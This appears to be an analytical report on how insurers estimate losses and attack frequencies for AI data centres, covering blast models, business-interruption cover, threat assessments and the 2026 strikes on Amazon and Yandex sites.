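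Regulators don't always accept an expert's estimate of the maximum loss. In 2015 EIOPA, the European Union's insurance regulator, was asked about an insurer with 2,000 homes within a 200-metre radius. The homes were insured for €110 million in total, and an expert had put the probable maximum loss at €6.6 million. EIOPA replied that the capital requirement for fire was based on the full €110 million. The rule includes fire and explosion caused by terrorist attacks, so a European insurer with a tenth of the campus's $500 million layer would have to base its requirement on $50 million, although its average loss from a successful attack would be $27.5 million.

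### Drawing circles around a blast

The first terrorism models came out after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers discovered how much they had insured in one small part of Manhattan. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) compares the three in common use: Sunstone, Touchstone and a model from Risk Management Solutions (RMS). The simplest method draws rings around the site of an explosion and assumes the same percentage of damage to everything within a given ring. The software then applies each policy's deductibles and limits to calculate the insured loss.

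*Fire Following Terrorism A Suggested Approach To Estimate The Loss Potential* (2017), by the reinsurer TransRe, uses three rings with damage shares of 100%, 25% and 10%. If one building on the imaginary campus fell in the inner ring, two in the middle and one in the outer, the estimated loss would be $5 billion plus $2.5 billion plus $500 million, or $8 billion. If the rings were centred off the campus and all four buildings fell in the outer ring, the estimate would be $2 billion. TransRe did not design the shares for data centres, and both estimates are far above the $250 million that the example treats as the usual loss.

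Rings are still useful to an insurer with thousands of properties, because they need little more than addresses and values and quickly show where too much insured value stands close together. Sunstone also draws separate rings for business interruption, since a police cordon may close businesses that the explosion did not damage. But unlike the RMS and Touchstone models, it does not adjust for a building's height, construction or use. All three leave out the spread of fire beyond the immediate target, which is a serious omission for a building full of electronics.

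Modellers began moving away from simple circles well before the AI boom. Insurance Journal (2015) reported on a model from Impact Forecasting, part of the broker Aon, that accounted for shielding by other structures and for the floor a policyholder occupied. Geoscience Australia, a government agency, built a model for the country's terrorism reinsurance pool that adds up losses to buildings, contents and business income. The agency's *Building Australia's Capacity to Estimate the Impact of Terrorist Blasts* says an estimate for central Sydney or Melbourne will be available within one working day.

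These models were designed mainly for city centres, where offices have very different contents from an AI data centre. A rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips costs about $8 million, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Bricks And Mortar*. At that price, destroying 31 racks would cause a loss of about $250 million.

### When the damage gets inside

*Quantifying Political Violence and Terrorism Risk in Data Centres*, a 2026 paper from the research company Synthetik, describes an engineering method. The method models how a particular building would respond to each scenario, and whether the damage would stay outside or reach the equipment. It calculates the damage share from that analysis, whereas the ring method takes it from a table.

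The paper's central finding, according to Global Reinsurance, is that losses jump once damage moves from the outside of a building to the inside. Damage usually stays local unless the structure fails, in which case it can spread through much of the facility. Synthetik calls this "a step change in loss severity rather than a linear increase". Two data centres with the same value in the same district can therefore have very different expected losses, and a small change in a scenario can greatly alter the estimated loss.

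The example's 5% and 60% are invented, but they have this shape, which matters to anyone insuring a layer. If an insurer replaced the two outcomes with a single damage share of 10.5%, the average loss would still be $525 million. But the insurer would expect to pay $500 million on the layer after every attack, nearly double the correct average of $275 million, and would expect the owner to bear $25 million, a tenth of the correct figure.

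Synthetik sells models of this kind to insurers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that similar-looking buildings carry very different risks. However, its chief operating officer, Tim Brewer, conceded in an interview for *Re/insurers seek more advanced PVT risk models for data centres* (Musselwhite, 2026) that existing models can be effective at sorting higher risks from lower ones.

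The 2026 attacks can't be used to check whether Synthetik is right, because Amazon hasn't published the cost of its losses or the share of its property that was damaged. Comparing Bahrain with the UAE is also unreliable. Bahrain lost more data, although its near miss should have been milder than the UAE's direct hits, but a second Bahrain zone went down in April and took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

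Storm modelling offers some support for the idea that the contents deserve more attention. When Lederer and colleagues assumed the most fragile contents, the expected loss at their Dallas campus rose to about 1.6 times the default, and with the most resilient it fell to about 0.8 times. The expected loss also fell when they counted more of the campus's value as contents and less as building, because hail mostly damages things that count as part of the building. I would expect that change to increase the expected loss from an attack that reached the equipment.

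 An engineering estimate also depends on details that owners do not always share with insurers before the policy starts.

### Water, smoke and the price of chips

A damage share based on the explosion alone omits the water and smoke damage that can follow. Firefighting water added to Amazon's damage in the Gulf, and in peacetime, leaking sprinklers accounted for 9.3% of data-centre loss costs in the FM claims review that Swiss Re cites. Smoke can ruin electronics that neither the flames nor the water reached.

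If water and smoke destroyed another 5% of a building in the example's usual case, the loss would double to $500 million. Every successful attack would then use up the whole layer, raising the layer's average payment from $275 million to $500 million. A modest error in estimating the effect of sprinklers would therefore matter much more to the layer's insurers than a large error in estimating the worst case.

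The cost of replacing the chips is also uncertain. Lederer and colleagues note that it has swung sharply over the past two years. If prices rose by a fifth after the owner declared its values, chips declared at $250 million would cost $300 million to replace. Most advanced AI sites buy from the same few manufacturers, so an insurer that undervalued the chips at one campus would probably have undervalued them at the others.

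### Repair time and lost income

For business interruption, the insured loss is a company's lost profit plus its unavoidable fixed costs, according to Canadian Underwriter. It is calculated by subtracting any costs the owner saves by being closed from the lost revenue, then multiplying the result by the length of the closure.

Suppose the owner rents out one building's computing capacity for $1.26 billion a year and would save $60 million a year in electricity if the building closed. The insurable loss of income from a closure is then $1.2 billion a year, or $100 million a month. If the usual attack closed the whole building for three months, the owner would lose $300 million of income, more than the $250 million of property damage. A severe attack that closed it for a year would cost the owner $1.2 billion in income.

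The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, publishes a model property policy, *Non-Marine Property Physical Loss or Damage Wording* (2024), that applies one overall limit to property damage and lost income together. A $500 million limit would not fully cover even the usual attack, which would cost $550 million with lost income included. The $275 million average is therefore correct only for a layer that covers property alone.

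Ordinary damage models estimate the length of a closure from the damage to the building. Brewer says this approach fails for data centres because a building may show little visible damage while the components inside need replacing. Wilde (2026) points out in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty* that some replacements take months to arrive and that custom-made equipment may have no substitute. The owner then has to test the site and reconnect its power before customers can return.

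Early reports are a poor guide to repair time. Two days after the first strikes in the Gulf, Amazon said recovery in the UAE was progressing, and AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited. The damaged facilities were still mostly offline six months later. In the example, an outage of six months instead of three would add $300 million to the interruption loss at a single building.

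A waiting period takes relatively little off the payout for a long closure. A 24-hour wait would cost the owner about $3.3 million, or 1% of a three-month loss. But it would rule out any claim for an outage shorter than a day, and Blum and Lederer write in *The big deal about data centers* that a few minutes of downtime at a large site can bring millions of dollars in penalties under service contracts.

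The owner can lose more after the cover ends. Wilde, a lawyer who writes from the policyholder's side, warns that standard cover lasts only until the owner should have finished the repairs, although customers who moved elsewhere may not come back. If a fifth of them stayed away, the owner in the example would keep losing roughly $20 million a month. The Lloyd's Market Association wording has an optional extension for the period after repairs, with its own time limit.

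### A delayed training run

The interruption calculation assumes that the damaged building was earning money. A building that only trains a new model may have no sales, and its owner can keep selling access to older models that run elsewhere. Canadian Underwriter describes a claim in which the insurer owed nothing for overheads because the policyholder's sales had not fallen and were still covering them. An AI developer could likewise lose half a year of training and be owed nothing for overheads.

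Insurers have long faced this problem with ordinary research laboratories. *BI Exposure on R&D* (Davidson, 2004) describes a substitute that pays one fiftieth of the laboratory's yearly spending for each week, or part of a week, that work stops. A developer that spent $2 billion a year on research at a campus would receive $40 million a week, or $1.04 billion for 26 weeks. The payment covers idle staff and other running costs, but not the value of releasing a model before a competitor does.

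Davidson also describes "advance profits" cover for research that is close to producing a new product. Payments begin on the date sales should have started, and the insurer compares actual results with a forecast agreed beforehand. This would suit a developer with a model close to release, if it and the insurer could agree on what the model would earn. For mixed research departments, Davidson recommends insuring the whole department separately, so that the owner does not claim for the same costs twice. Many data centre campuses are also mixed, because they both train models and serve customers.

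None of this cover is automatic. In the Lloyd's Market Association wording, research and development has its own limit, and the policy does not cover research and development if that limit is left blank in the schedule.

### Lost data and customers' losses

The same wording excludes data and "any amount pertaining to the value of such Data". It defines data to include code and any other information a computer can store, which would seem to include a trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An owner can buy limited cover for the cost of reproducing data, but the payment would not recreate records that existed nowhere else. Amazon's permanent losses in the Gulf were of such records. A developer with a recent copy of its model at another site would avoid most such losses.

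The property figure also leaves out customers' own losses, which the owner's insurer will normally pay for only if the owner is liable and has suitable cover. Mondaq reports that when a data centre is leased, the landlord most commonly insures the building and the tenant insures its own equipment. If a tenant owned the chips on the imaginary campus, most of a $250 million loss might fall on the tenant's insurers. The landlord could still owe the tenant rent credits for the interruption.

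### Outages without damage at the site

An outage that stopped all four buildings for a week would cost the owner about $92 million at the rate used above. If damage to the public grid caused the outage, the campus would have no property loss, and a model that calculated lost income from building damage would miss the whole amount.

In the Lloyd's Market Association wording, the extension for interrupted services has its own limit and a waiting period. The part that covers property damage after a power failure would not pay if the failure came from a missile strike on a power station and the policy excluded war. It also excludes deliberate interruptions by the supplier, so an owner might have no claim if a power company shut down part of its network as a precaution after an attack elsewhere.

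A police cordon can close an undamaged site too. The wording covers closure by a civil or military authority separately, starting after a set number of hours and ending after a set number of days. *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026) reports that three financial regulators have given different answers on data-centre outages, and that none has settled who pays.

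## Turning threat intelligence into a chance of attack

A successful attack on the imaginary $20 billion campus would cause an average property loss of $525 million. If an insurer expects one such attack every 100 years, the loss averages about $5 million a year. If it expects one every 10,000 years, the average is about $50,000. Storm modellers can estimate frequency from decades of weather records, but insurers have to rely on threat intelligence to estimate the frequency of attacks. Threat intelligence is collected and assessed information about who might attack, why, and with what ability.

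Analysts try to distinguish between intent, capability and opportunity. Intent is the wish to attack, capability is the people, money and skill to do it, and opportunity is the chance to reach the site despite the police and the site's security. A foreign air force has the capability to destroy almost any data centre, but in peacetime it normally has no intent to. Someone who threatens a site online has expressed intent but may have no capability. The owner can do more to reduce opportunity than to reduce intent or capability.

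Suppose analysts expect two attempted attacks a year on data centres in one country. They think one in 100 attempts would target a particular campus and one in ten would cause damage. The campus's chance of a damaging attack is then 2 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.2% a year. All three inputs rest largely on judgement.

### Where the information comes from

There is still no comprehensive database of attacks on technology from which to count past attempts. Lubrano, writing for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, wants researchers to recode the relevant cases in existing databases. Until they do, the broader categories are a poor substitute. Europol attributed between 26% and 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in each year from 2023 to 2025 to left-wing and anarchist groups, but those figures include foiled attacks and attacks unrelated to technology.

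Anyone who does the recoding will also have to decide which incidents to count. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That was an attack on the AI industry, but a property insurer can learn little from it about data centres. Protests are easier to find. ACLED, a group that monitors political violence and protest, now tracks demonstrations against data centres on its *United States and Canada* pages, but very few demonstrators go on to commit arson.

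Governments publish threat levels, but these are too general for pricing the risk to a single site. Britain's levels range from "low" (an attack is highly unlikely) to "critical" (an attack is highly likely in the near future), and they cover an attack of any size on any target in the country.

Private intelligence firms offer more detail, including satellite images and verified reports from the ground. David Heathcote of McKenzie Intelligence Services, one such firm, told Recamara (*From missiles to missed payments*) that insurers short of reliable data tend to reduce capacity or pause new cover. His firm benefits if insurers agree, but underwriters in other lines of insurance do the same when they lack information about what they are covering.

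Site surveys are the oldest method. An engineer visits the property and reports on its security, and the insurer declines to cover the worst sites. According to Gordon Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002), insurers before 2001 used surveys to choose which risks to accept, but supply and demand set the price, and insurers did not calculate how often attacks would occur.

### What "realistic possibility" means

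Pool Re's *Media and communications Sector terrorism threat assessment* (2026) is a good public example of the material underwriters have to work with. It covers Britain and uses intelligence up to 26 January 2026, five weeks before Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites. Its main finding is a "realistic possibility" that terrorists could intend to attack British data centres. The phrase comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts use so that readers interpret words like "likely" in the same way.

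| Phrase | Probability in Pool Re's assessment |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | More than 90% |
| Highly likely | 76–90% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–54% |
| Unlikely | 25–39% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–24% |
| Remote chance | Less than 10% |

The 40–54% range cannot be the chance that terrorists will attack a given site this year. Britain has more than 520 data centres, according to WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026), so that reading would mean expecting between 208 and 281 attacks on them every year. Pool Re's list of past British cases contains one plot, from 2007.

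The percentage refers to whether terrorists could have the intent to attack, which Pool Re defines as the desire or determination to attack a site. Pool Re notes that the threat also depends on capability and on the country's security measures. The finding has no time limit, so to reach an annual chance for one site, an underwriter has to supply several numbers that Pool Re does not provide. Suppose the chance that somebody has the intent is 47%, the chance that they make an attempt this year is 10%, and the chance that the attempt causes damage is 20%. The chance of a damaging attack somewhere in Britain is 0.94%, or about one in 55,000 per site if spread evenly over 520 sites. If the underwriter thinks a well-known AI campus is 20 times as attractive as the average site, its chance rises to about one in 2,800. The 10%, the 20% and the factor of 20 are all invented, and they affect the answer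 far more than the choice between 40% and 54%.

Most of Pool Re's other findings concern what an attack would be like if one happened. It considers an attacker "likely" to hold extreme right-wing, left-wing, anarchist or single-issue views. It thinks it "unlikely" that Islamist terrorists currently intend to attack data centres, because they aim for mass casualties. An attacker would "almost certainly" put damage to the site ahead of harm to the people there, and would be "highly likely" to be a lone individual or small cell using a simple method, such as arson. Pool Re sees a realistic possibility that terrorists could manage a more sophisticated attack, but a complicated plot would give the police more chances to stop it. It also sees a realistic possibility of an insider threat from staff.

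These findings are more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its frequency. The campus example assumed that one successful attack in ten was severe. If "highly likely" means 76–90%, and simple attacks are the minor ones, the severe share could be as high as 24%. At 24%, the average loss would be $910 million instead of $525 million. But simple attacks are not always minor. One at Grünheide cost Tesla several hundred million euros.

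Pool Re assesses terrorism, so military strikes are outside its remit. An insurer that sells full political violence cover would need a separate estimate for war, which has caused nearly all the known damage to data centres in 2026.

### A score out of 25

Companies also buy threat reports that score each danger. Security on Screen's *Data Centre Threat Report* (2026) rates 32 groups, types of crime and companies out of 25. Its charts score intent and capability out of five and multiply the two. Religious extremism, for example, gets three for intent and five for capability, which makes 15.

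The forecast then rates religious extremism at 17 and many other groups at 21, 22 or 23. None of these scores is the product of two whole numbers from one to five, so the ratings must include some further adjustment. The labels are also inconsistent, as a score of 21 is "severe" for hostile states but "critical" for Friends of the Earth, an environmental charity.

Friends of the Earth scores 21 and terrorism connected with Northern Ireland scores 9. The same report describes the February protests that the charity joined as largely peaceful, with marches and leaflets. A high score for a busy campaign group may help a security manager staff the gate during a demonstration, but it would mislead an underwriter, who could wrongly conclude that the charity is more than twice as likely as a terrorist group to destroy a building.

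Scores like these can at best rank threats. They have no unit, so a score of 21 can't be converted into an annual chance of attack. After the March strikes in the Gulf, the forecast for hostile states rose from 21 to 23. An insurer covering sites in Dubai would have needed to know whether the chance of an attack had risen by a tenth or a hundredfold, which the change in score doesn't show.

### Models that produce a frequency

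Some of the terrorism models developed after 2001 estimate how often attacks will occur. In *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* (2002), John Major of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter proposed borrowing methods from wartime operations research, including game theory and search theory. Game theory studies choices that depend on an opponent's choices. Search theory was developed to find submarines and can also be used to find plotters. Woo's model, which RMS launched in September 2002, also used game theory, because attackers, unlike storms, react to defences. Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002) reported that senior American officials had contributed their judgements to the model through a security forum sponsored by the CIA.

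A model of this kind starts with the number of plots and attacks expected in a country each year, then divides them by type of attack and by target. Modellers can change either the total or the split on its own. RMS's *Terrorism Modeling* (2018) kept the overall frequency the same for the United States, Britain, France and three other countries, but revised the probabilities of different types of attack. If modellers raised the share of attacks aimed at data centres from 1% to 3%, the chance of attack at each site would triple, even with no change in the total expected for the country.

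The overall frequency comes partly from counting past attacks. RMS's *Paris in the Winter* (2015) listed four successful large plots in North America and Western Europe in the 13 years after September 2001, or about 0.3 a year. They were in Madrid, London, Boston and Paris, and none was aimed at a data centre. With only four events, the standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one every 12 years to one every 15 months.

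Woo argued that the count was nevertheless more stable than it looked, because terrorism insurance is "essentially insurance against failure of counter-terrorism". Woo (2013) testified to Congress that six hurricanes could strike the United States in one year, but that a year-long wave of successful terrorist attacks was extremely unlikely because the police would respond vigorously to the first. The argument is reasonable for small groups in countries with strong police forces, although Paris suffered another major attack ten months after the one on RMS's list. It doesn't apply to wars, because police could not stop the Russian or Ukrainian armed forces after their first strike on a data centre. Yandex lost three sites in four days.

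A short period without attacks is also weak evidence that the risk is low. *The Frequency of Terrorist Attacks* (Woo, 2005) discussed why the American mainland had gone four years without a successful attack. Even if the true rate had been one every two years, four years without an attack would have happened by chance about one time in seven. The record for frontier training campuses is shorter still. If ten campuses each ran for a year without an attack, each campus's chance of attack could easily be 5% a year, because at that rate all ten would escape about 60% of the time.

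### Asking experts

When there are too few past events to estimate a probability from, modellers ask experts. In structured expert judgement, each expert gives probabilities separately, often after answering test questions whose answers the organisers already know. The organisers then give more weight to the experts who did well on the test.

The way an insurer combines the experts' answers can greatly change its estimate. Suppose three experts put the annual chance of an attack on a campus at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The simple average is 1.2%, most of which comes from the most worried expert. If that expert did badly on the test, the insurer might weight the three answers at 50%, 40% and 10% respectively, and its estimate would fall to 0.55% without any new information about attackers.

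Experts may also have to judge how attacks are connected. *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner, 2018) illustrates this problem with terrorism insurance. If two sites each have a 1% annual chance of attack and the attacks are independent, the chance that both are attacked in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If an attack on one raises the chance at the other to 30%, that figure rises to 30 in 10,000. An insurer that covers a share of both sites needs to know this joint chance as much as the 1% for each site.

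### Choosing a comparison group

The simplest estimate divides the number of sites attacked by the number that could have been attacked. Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon sites in March 2026, as Mint reports. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, in *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat*, cites a count of about 230 data centres built or under development in six Arab countries. The Finnish newspaper Kansan Uutiset, in *Kuuma ilmasto ja halpa sähkö vetävät datakeskuksia eri suuntiin*, puts the worldwide total above 11,800.

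| Comparison group | Hit in 2026 | Size of group | Share hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's availability zones in the UAE, March | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Data centres in six Arab countries, March | 3 | About 230 | 1.3% |
| Data centres worldwide, March | 3 | More than 11,800 | 0.025% |
| Data centres worldwide, including Kyiv and Russia | About 18 | More than 11,800 | 0.15% |

The three March strikes imply a chance of attack of 1.3% if the comparison group is regional and 0.025% if it is worldwide, a difference of about 50 times. The regional figure is more useful for a site in Dubai, though it is probably too low for an American-owned one because the group includes locally owned sites and some not yet built. Most data centres in the worldwide group were out of reach of Iranian drones. For a campus in Texas, even 0.15% is probably too high, since every site in that count was in or near a country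 at war.

The number of data centres hit is also uncertain. DC Byte, a market research firm, counted five affected sites out of 233 in *Assessing the Impact of the Middle East Conflict on Data Centres* (2026) and called this "between 1 and 2%", although it is 2.1%. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) used the same total to stress that the war had affected only a handful. That could fairly reassure an investor in the whole region, but it was less reassuring for Amazon.

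Counting sites also treats a small server building and a giant campus as equally likely targets. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* puts the world's data-centre capacity at 67.7 gigawatts, so the imaginary 400-megawatt campus would have about 0.6% of it. If attackers chose sites in proportion to capacity, 18 attacks a year would mean one on the campus roughly every nine years, compared with one every 650 years or so if they chose sites at random. Attackers do neither, but an insurer of very large sites should worry that counting by site understates its risk.

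### Building near wars

The insurance broker Howden measured exposure by distance from fighting in its September report, *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*. Rosanes (2026) covered the report in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*. Press accounts differ on what its main figure measures. According to Világgazdaság, the data-centre capacity located 10 to 15 kilometres from active conflict zones in 2025 equalled about 60% of the amount recorded in the previous five years. Adnkronos' *Data center e AI esposti a rischi crescenti* gives the same percentage, but for floor area built within that distance. On that reading, construction near conflict zones in 2025 ran at about three times its average pace over the previous five years.

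The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac* instead reports that 60% of all capacity added between 2020 and 2024 was that close to a conflict zone, four times the total for 2015 to 2019. This is very hard to believe, because the United States has 43% of the world's capacity and most of the rest is also far from any war. The Hungarian and Italian accounts are much more plausible.

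Even on that reading, the figure measures how much property is near a war, not how likely it is to be attacked. A 15-kilometre radius would also have missed some of the worst losses of 2026, including those in the UAE, which was at peace in 2025, and at Yandex's Sasovo site, which is hundreds of kilometres from the front line. DC Byte suggests that owners and investors may start to consider missile defences and the distance to military or industrial sites. These factors would be more useful to an insurer assessing the risk of long-range strikes.

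### Updating the estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence. On 11 March 2026 Iranian media reported that the Revolutionary Guards had named facilities in the region belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies as "legitimate targets". Suppose an insurer had put the chance of an attack on one of these sites in the next month at 1%, and that such threats come before 60% of attacks but also appear in 10% of months without one. The revised chance is 0.6% / (0.6% + 9.9%), or about 5.7%. If the Guards made threats in half of all months without an attack, the same announcement would raise the chance only to about 1.2%. An insurer therefore needs records of threats that were not followed by attacks, as well as of attacks.

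The same rule can combine an older estimate with the March strikes. Suppose an underwriter had expected one attack per 1,000 site-years (a site-year is one site operating for one year), with as much confidence as if they had seen one attack in 1,000 site-years. Adding three attacks in 230 site-years gives four in 1,230, or 0.33% a year. An underwriter who started from the same 0.1% but with a tenth of the confidence, equivalent to 100 site-years of observation, would get 0.94%.

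Both calculations treat the three strikes as independent, although they came from one campaign. If the underwriters counted the campaign as a single event, their estimates would be 0.16% and 0.33%. The same evidence and the same starting estimate can thus lead to results that differ almost sixfold. Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, warned Congress that insurers are more hesitant to put capital at risk when they have less confidence in such estimates.

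## What insurers cannot know about attackers' intentions

Attackers choose a target, learn about it, hide their plans and may change them when the owner improves its defences, so insurers cannot treat attacks as random, as storm modellers can treat hurricanes. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can also react to a forecast.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrate how a forecast can change attackers' choices with the example of experts who rank five possible attacks. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the attacks at the top because defenders will have prepared for them, and the experts would then be wrong. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might choose the attack the experts rate most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking correct even if the experts had chosen it at random. Insurers mostly keep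 their estimates for individual sites confidential, which limits the problem, but a published threat report could steer attackers away from the attacks it ranks highest or towards them.

### Why Cox objects to multiplying

Analysts often define terrorism risk as the chance of an attempt (threat) × the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) × the loss if it does (consequence). If the imaginary $20 billion campus faces one attempt every 50 years, with a one-in-ten chance of success and an average loss of $525 million when an attempt succeeds, the expected loss is about $1 million a year. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works, found that most people in the field still think in these terms.

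In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected to a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security was using to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. He argued that the three numbers are subjective and that the formula ignores correlations between them. Attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed, so the threat to a site depends partly on its vulnerability.

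An example from Brown and Cox also applies to two data centres. Everyone agrees that an attack on site A has a 30% chance of succeeding and an attack on site B has a 60% chance. The attacker can make only one attempt and cares only about success. Before choosing a site, the attacker may be able to find out for certain whether an attack would work.

| What the attacker can find out | A attacked | A damaged | B attacked | B damaged |
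|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 40% | 12% | 60% | 60% |
| Whether each attack would work (choosing A if both would) | 30% | 30% | 42% | 42% |

In the middle row, an insurer might correctly estimate a 60% chance of an attempt on B. Multiplying that by the agreed 60% chance of success gives a 36% chance of damage, but the true figure is 60%, because the attacker tries B only after learning that the attack will work. The formula would give the right answer if "vulnerability" meant the chance of success once this attacker had decided to attack. An insurer can't get that number from a site survey, because it depends on what the attacker knows.

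Brown and Cox suggest that better-informed attackers can be less dangerous, because they give up on attacks that would fail. In the bottom row, the chance of an attack does fall to 72%, but every attack succeeds, so the chance of damage, which is what insurers pay for, rises from 60% to 72%.

Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. In another of their invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, which suggests spending on defences against A. But skilled attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks, and unskilled attackers nearly all of type B. Both groups succeeded more often with B: skilled attackers 91% of the time, compared with 50% for A, and unskilled attackers 10%, compared with 5%. Defences that pushed both groups from A to B would therefore roughly double each group's success rate.

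Cox would replace the formula with a model in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence. The model still requires judgement, because the defender must make assumptions about what attackers want.

### The case for calculating anyway

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which had defended expected losses as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. The paper argued that every probability, whether of an earthquake or an attack, depends on what the analyst currently knows. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, that toy examples don't prove Brown and Cox's methods would work at full scale, and that his paper had already identified the method's limitations.

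In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox argued that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attacker has. They also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research for the claim that expert forecasts of conflict are slightly less useful than random guesses. That claim is too sweeping, since some people did much better than chance in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments.

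Their point about a crisis-warning system funded by the US military is more troubling for insurers. Ezell had cited the system's target of 80% accuracy. An evaluation found that simple models could come close to that target by relying on recent events, but would miss every new outbreak of conflict. Such a model could have scored well for years and still missed the Gulf strikes of March 2026.

Insurers have to quote a price or decline the business even while Cox and Ezell disagree. The two-site example suggests that the objection matters most to an insurer that covers only site A. As the attacker learns more, the chance of damage there goes from zero to 30%, but the chance of damage at one site or the other rises only from 60% to 72%. An insurer with equal shares in both sites can therefore tolerate a lot of ignorance about the attacker. Brown and Cox recommend planning for the whole range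 of plausible probabilities, and an insurer could do so by adding a margin for uncertainty to the price.

### Secret plans and plans that do not exist yet

Once somebody has made a plan, the police may discover it, as the FBI did when Seth Pendley described his to an undercover officer. Insurers normally hear about it only after an arrest or an attack. A quiet period may mean that an attacker is waiting. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success is high enough. More patient attackers make fewer attempts and succeed in a larger share of them. An insurer that saw few attempts, most of them failures by impatient people, could underestimate both how often attacks would succeed and how much they would cost.

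Spying cannot uncover a plan that nobody has made yet. Russia had been attacking data centres in Kyiv for weeks by the time Ukrainian drones reached Yandex's site at Sasovo on 8 October. President Zelenskiy said that day that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion" and that Russia kept hitting Ukraine's data centres, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says second data centre hit by drone attack* (2026).

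If Ukraine's decision was retaliation, an insurer covering Yandex for the whole of 2026 could not have discovered that decision in January, though Ukraine may have prepared the option much earlier. The insurer would have done better to ask what might provoke such a decision, and how quickly it could withdraw cover or change the price afterwards.

### What was the target at Sasovo?

The motive for an attack can remain unclear even after the damage is known. The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a factory that makes precision metalworking machines and counts Russia's defence industry among its customers. Britain sanctioned the factory in 2024. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reported that the intended target could have been the data centre, the factory or both.

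Company statements did not settle the matter. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* compared versions of Yandex's announcement in the Russian press. RBC quoted the company as blaming the fire on a drone attack, but Interfax's almost identical quotation mentioned only an "incident".

The intended target matters to an insurer because it affects the risk at other sites. If the drones were aimed at Sasta, insurers should avoid data centres next to arms suppliers. If they were aimed at Yandex, all its large sites were in danger. Suppose an insurer thought the two explanations equally likely, and put the chance of another Yandex site being hit within days at 40% if Yandex was the target and 2% if it was not. After Sasovo, its overall estimate of that chance would be 21%. When drones hit Yandex's Kaluga site the next day, the insurer would use Bayes' rule to raise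 its estimate of the chance that Yandex had been the target at Sasovo from 50% to about 95%.

That figure is probably too high, because the Kaluga data centre is in an industrial park and might have been hit because of its neighbours. However, Ukraine hit a third Yandex site in Vladimir two days later. Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes* reports that a senior official told Politico the Ukrainians wanted to show that "both sides can play in this game". Together with Zelenskiy's remark, this evidence leaves little doubt that Ukraine was attacking data centres deliberately, but it does not prove what the first drones were aimed at.

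Even an attacker's own explanation may be unreliable. Abuwasel (2026) recounts in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March strikes on Amazon and said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages. A government at war has reasons to exaggerate its reach and to present whatever it hit as a military target.

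### Facts that governments and owners keep to themselves

Some facts that would change an insurer's estimate are known to people who can't or won't share them. An intelligence agency may keep a specific warning secret to protect its source. Government policy may be secret too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States adopt a strategy for deterring attacks on AI infrastructure, with a "largely classified" internal policy and a deliberately vague public version. The vagueness may help deter attackers, but insurers would have to guess how the government would respond to an attack, and so how much a rival has to fear.

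A data centre's customers can also make it a target. UNIDIR found no public information on whether the Amazon sites that Iran hit were contributing to military operations, and noted that data centres often run both civilian and military work. In the Politico report, the legal scholar Kubo Mačák explains that a data centre can lawfully be a target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a concrete military advantage. Operators often have little freedom to disclose the information needed to judge this. Abuwasel recommends that risk assessments consider military use by other tenants, but a company renting a few racks may have no way to find out about such use.

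Owners sometimes conceal even the location of a site. According to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*, the investigative outlet Verstka found that Yandex had blurred four of its cloud data centres on its own maps and that searching by address did not identify them. This could be a sensible precaution, but an insurer using those maps to check how much it had insured in one area might miss the sites.

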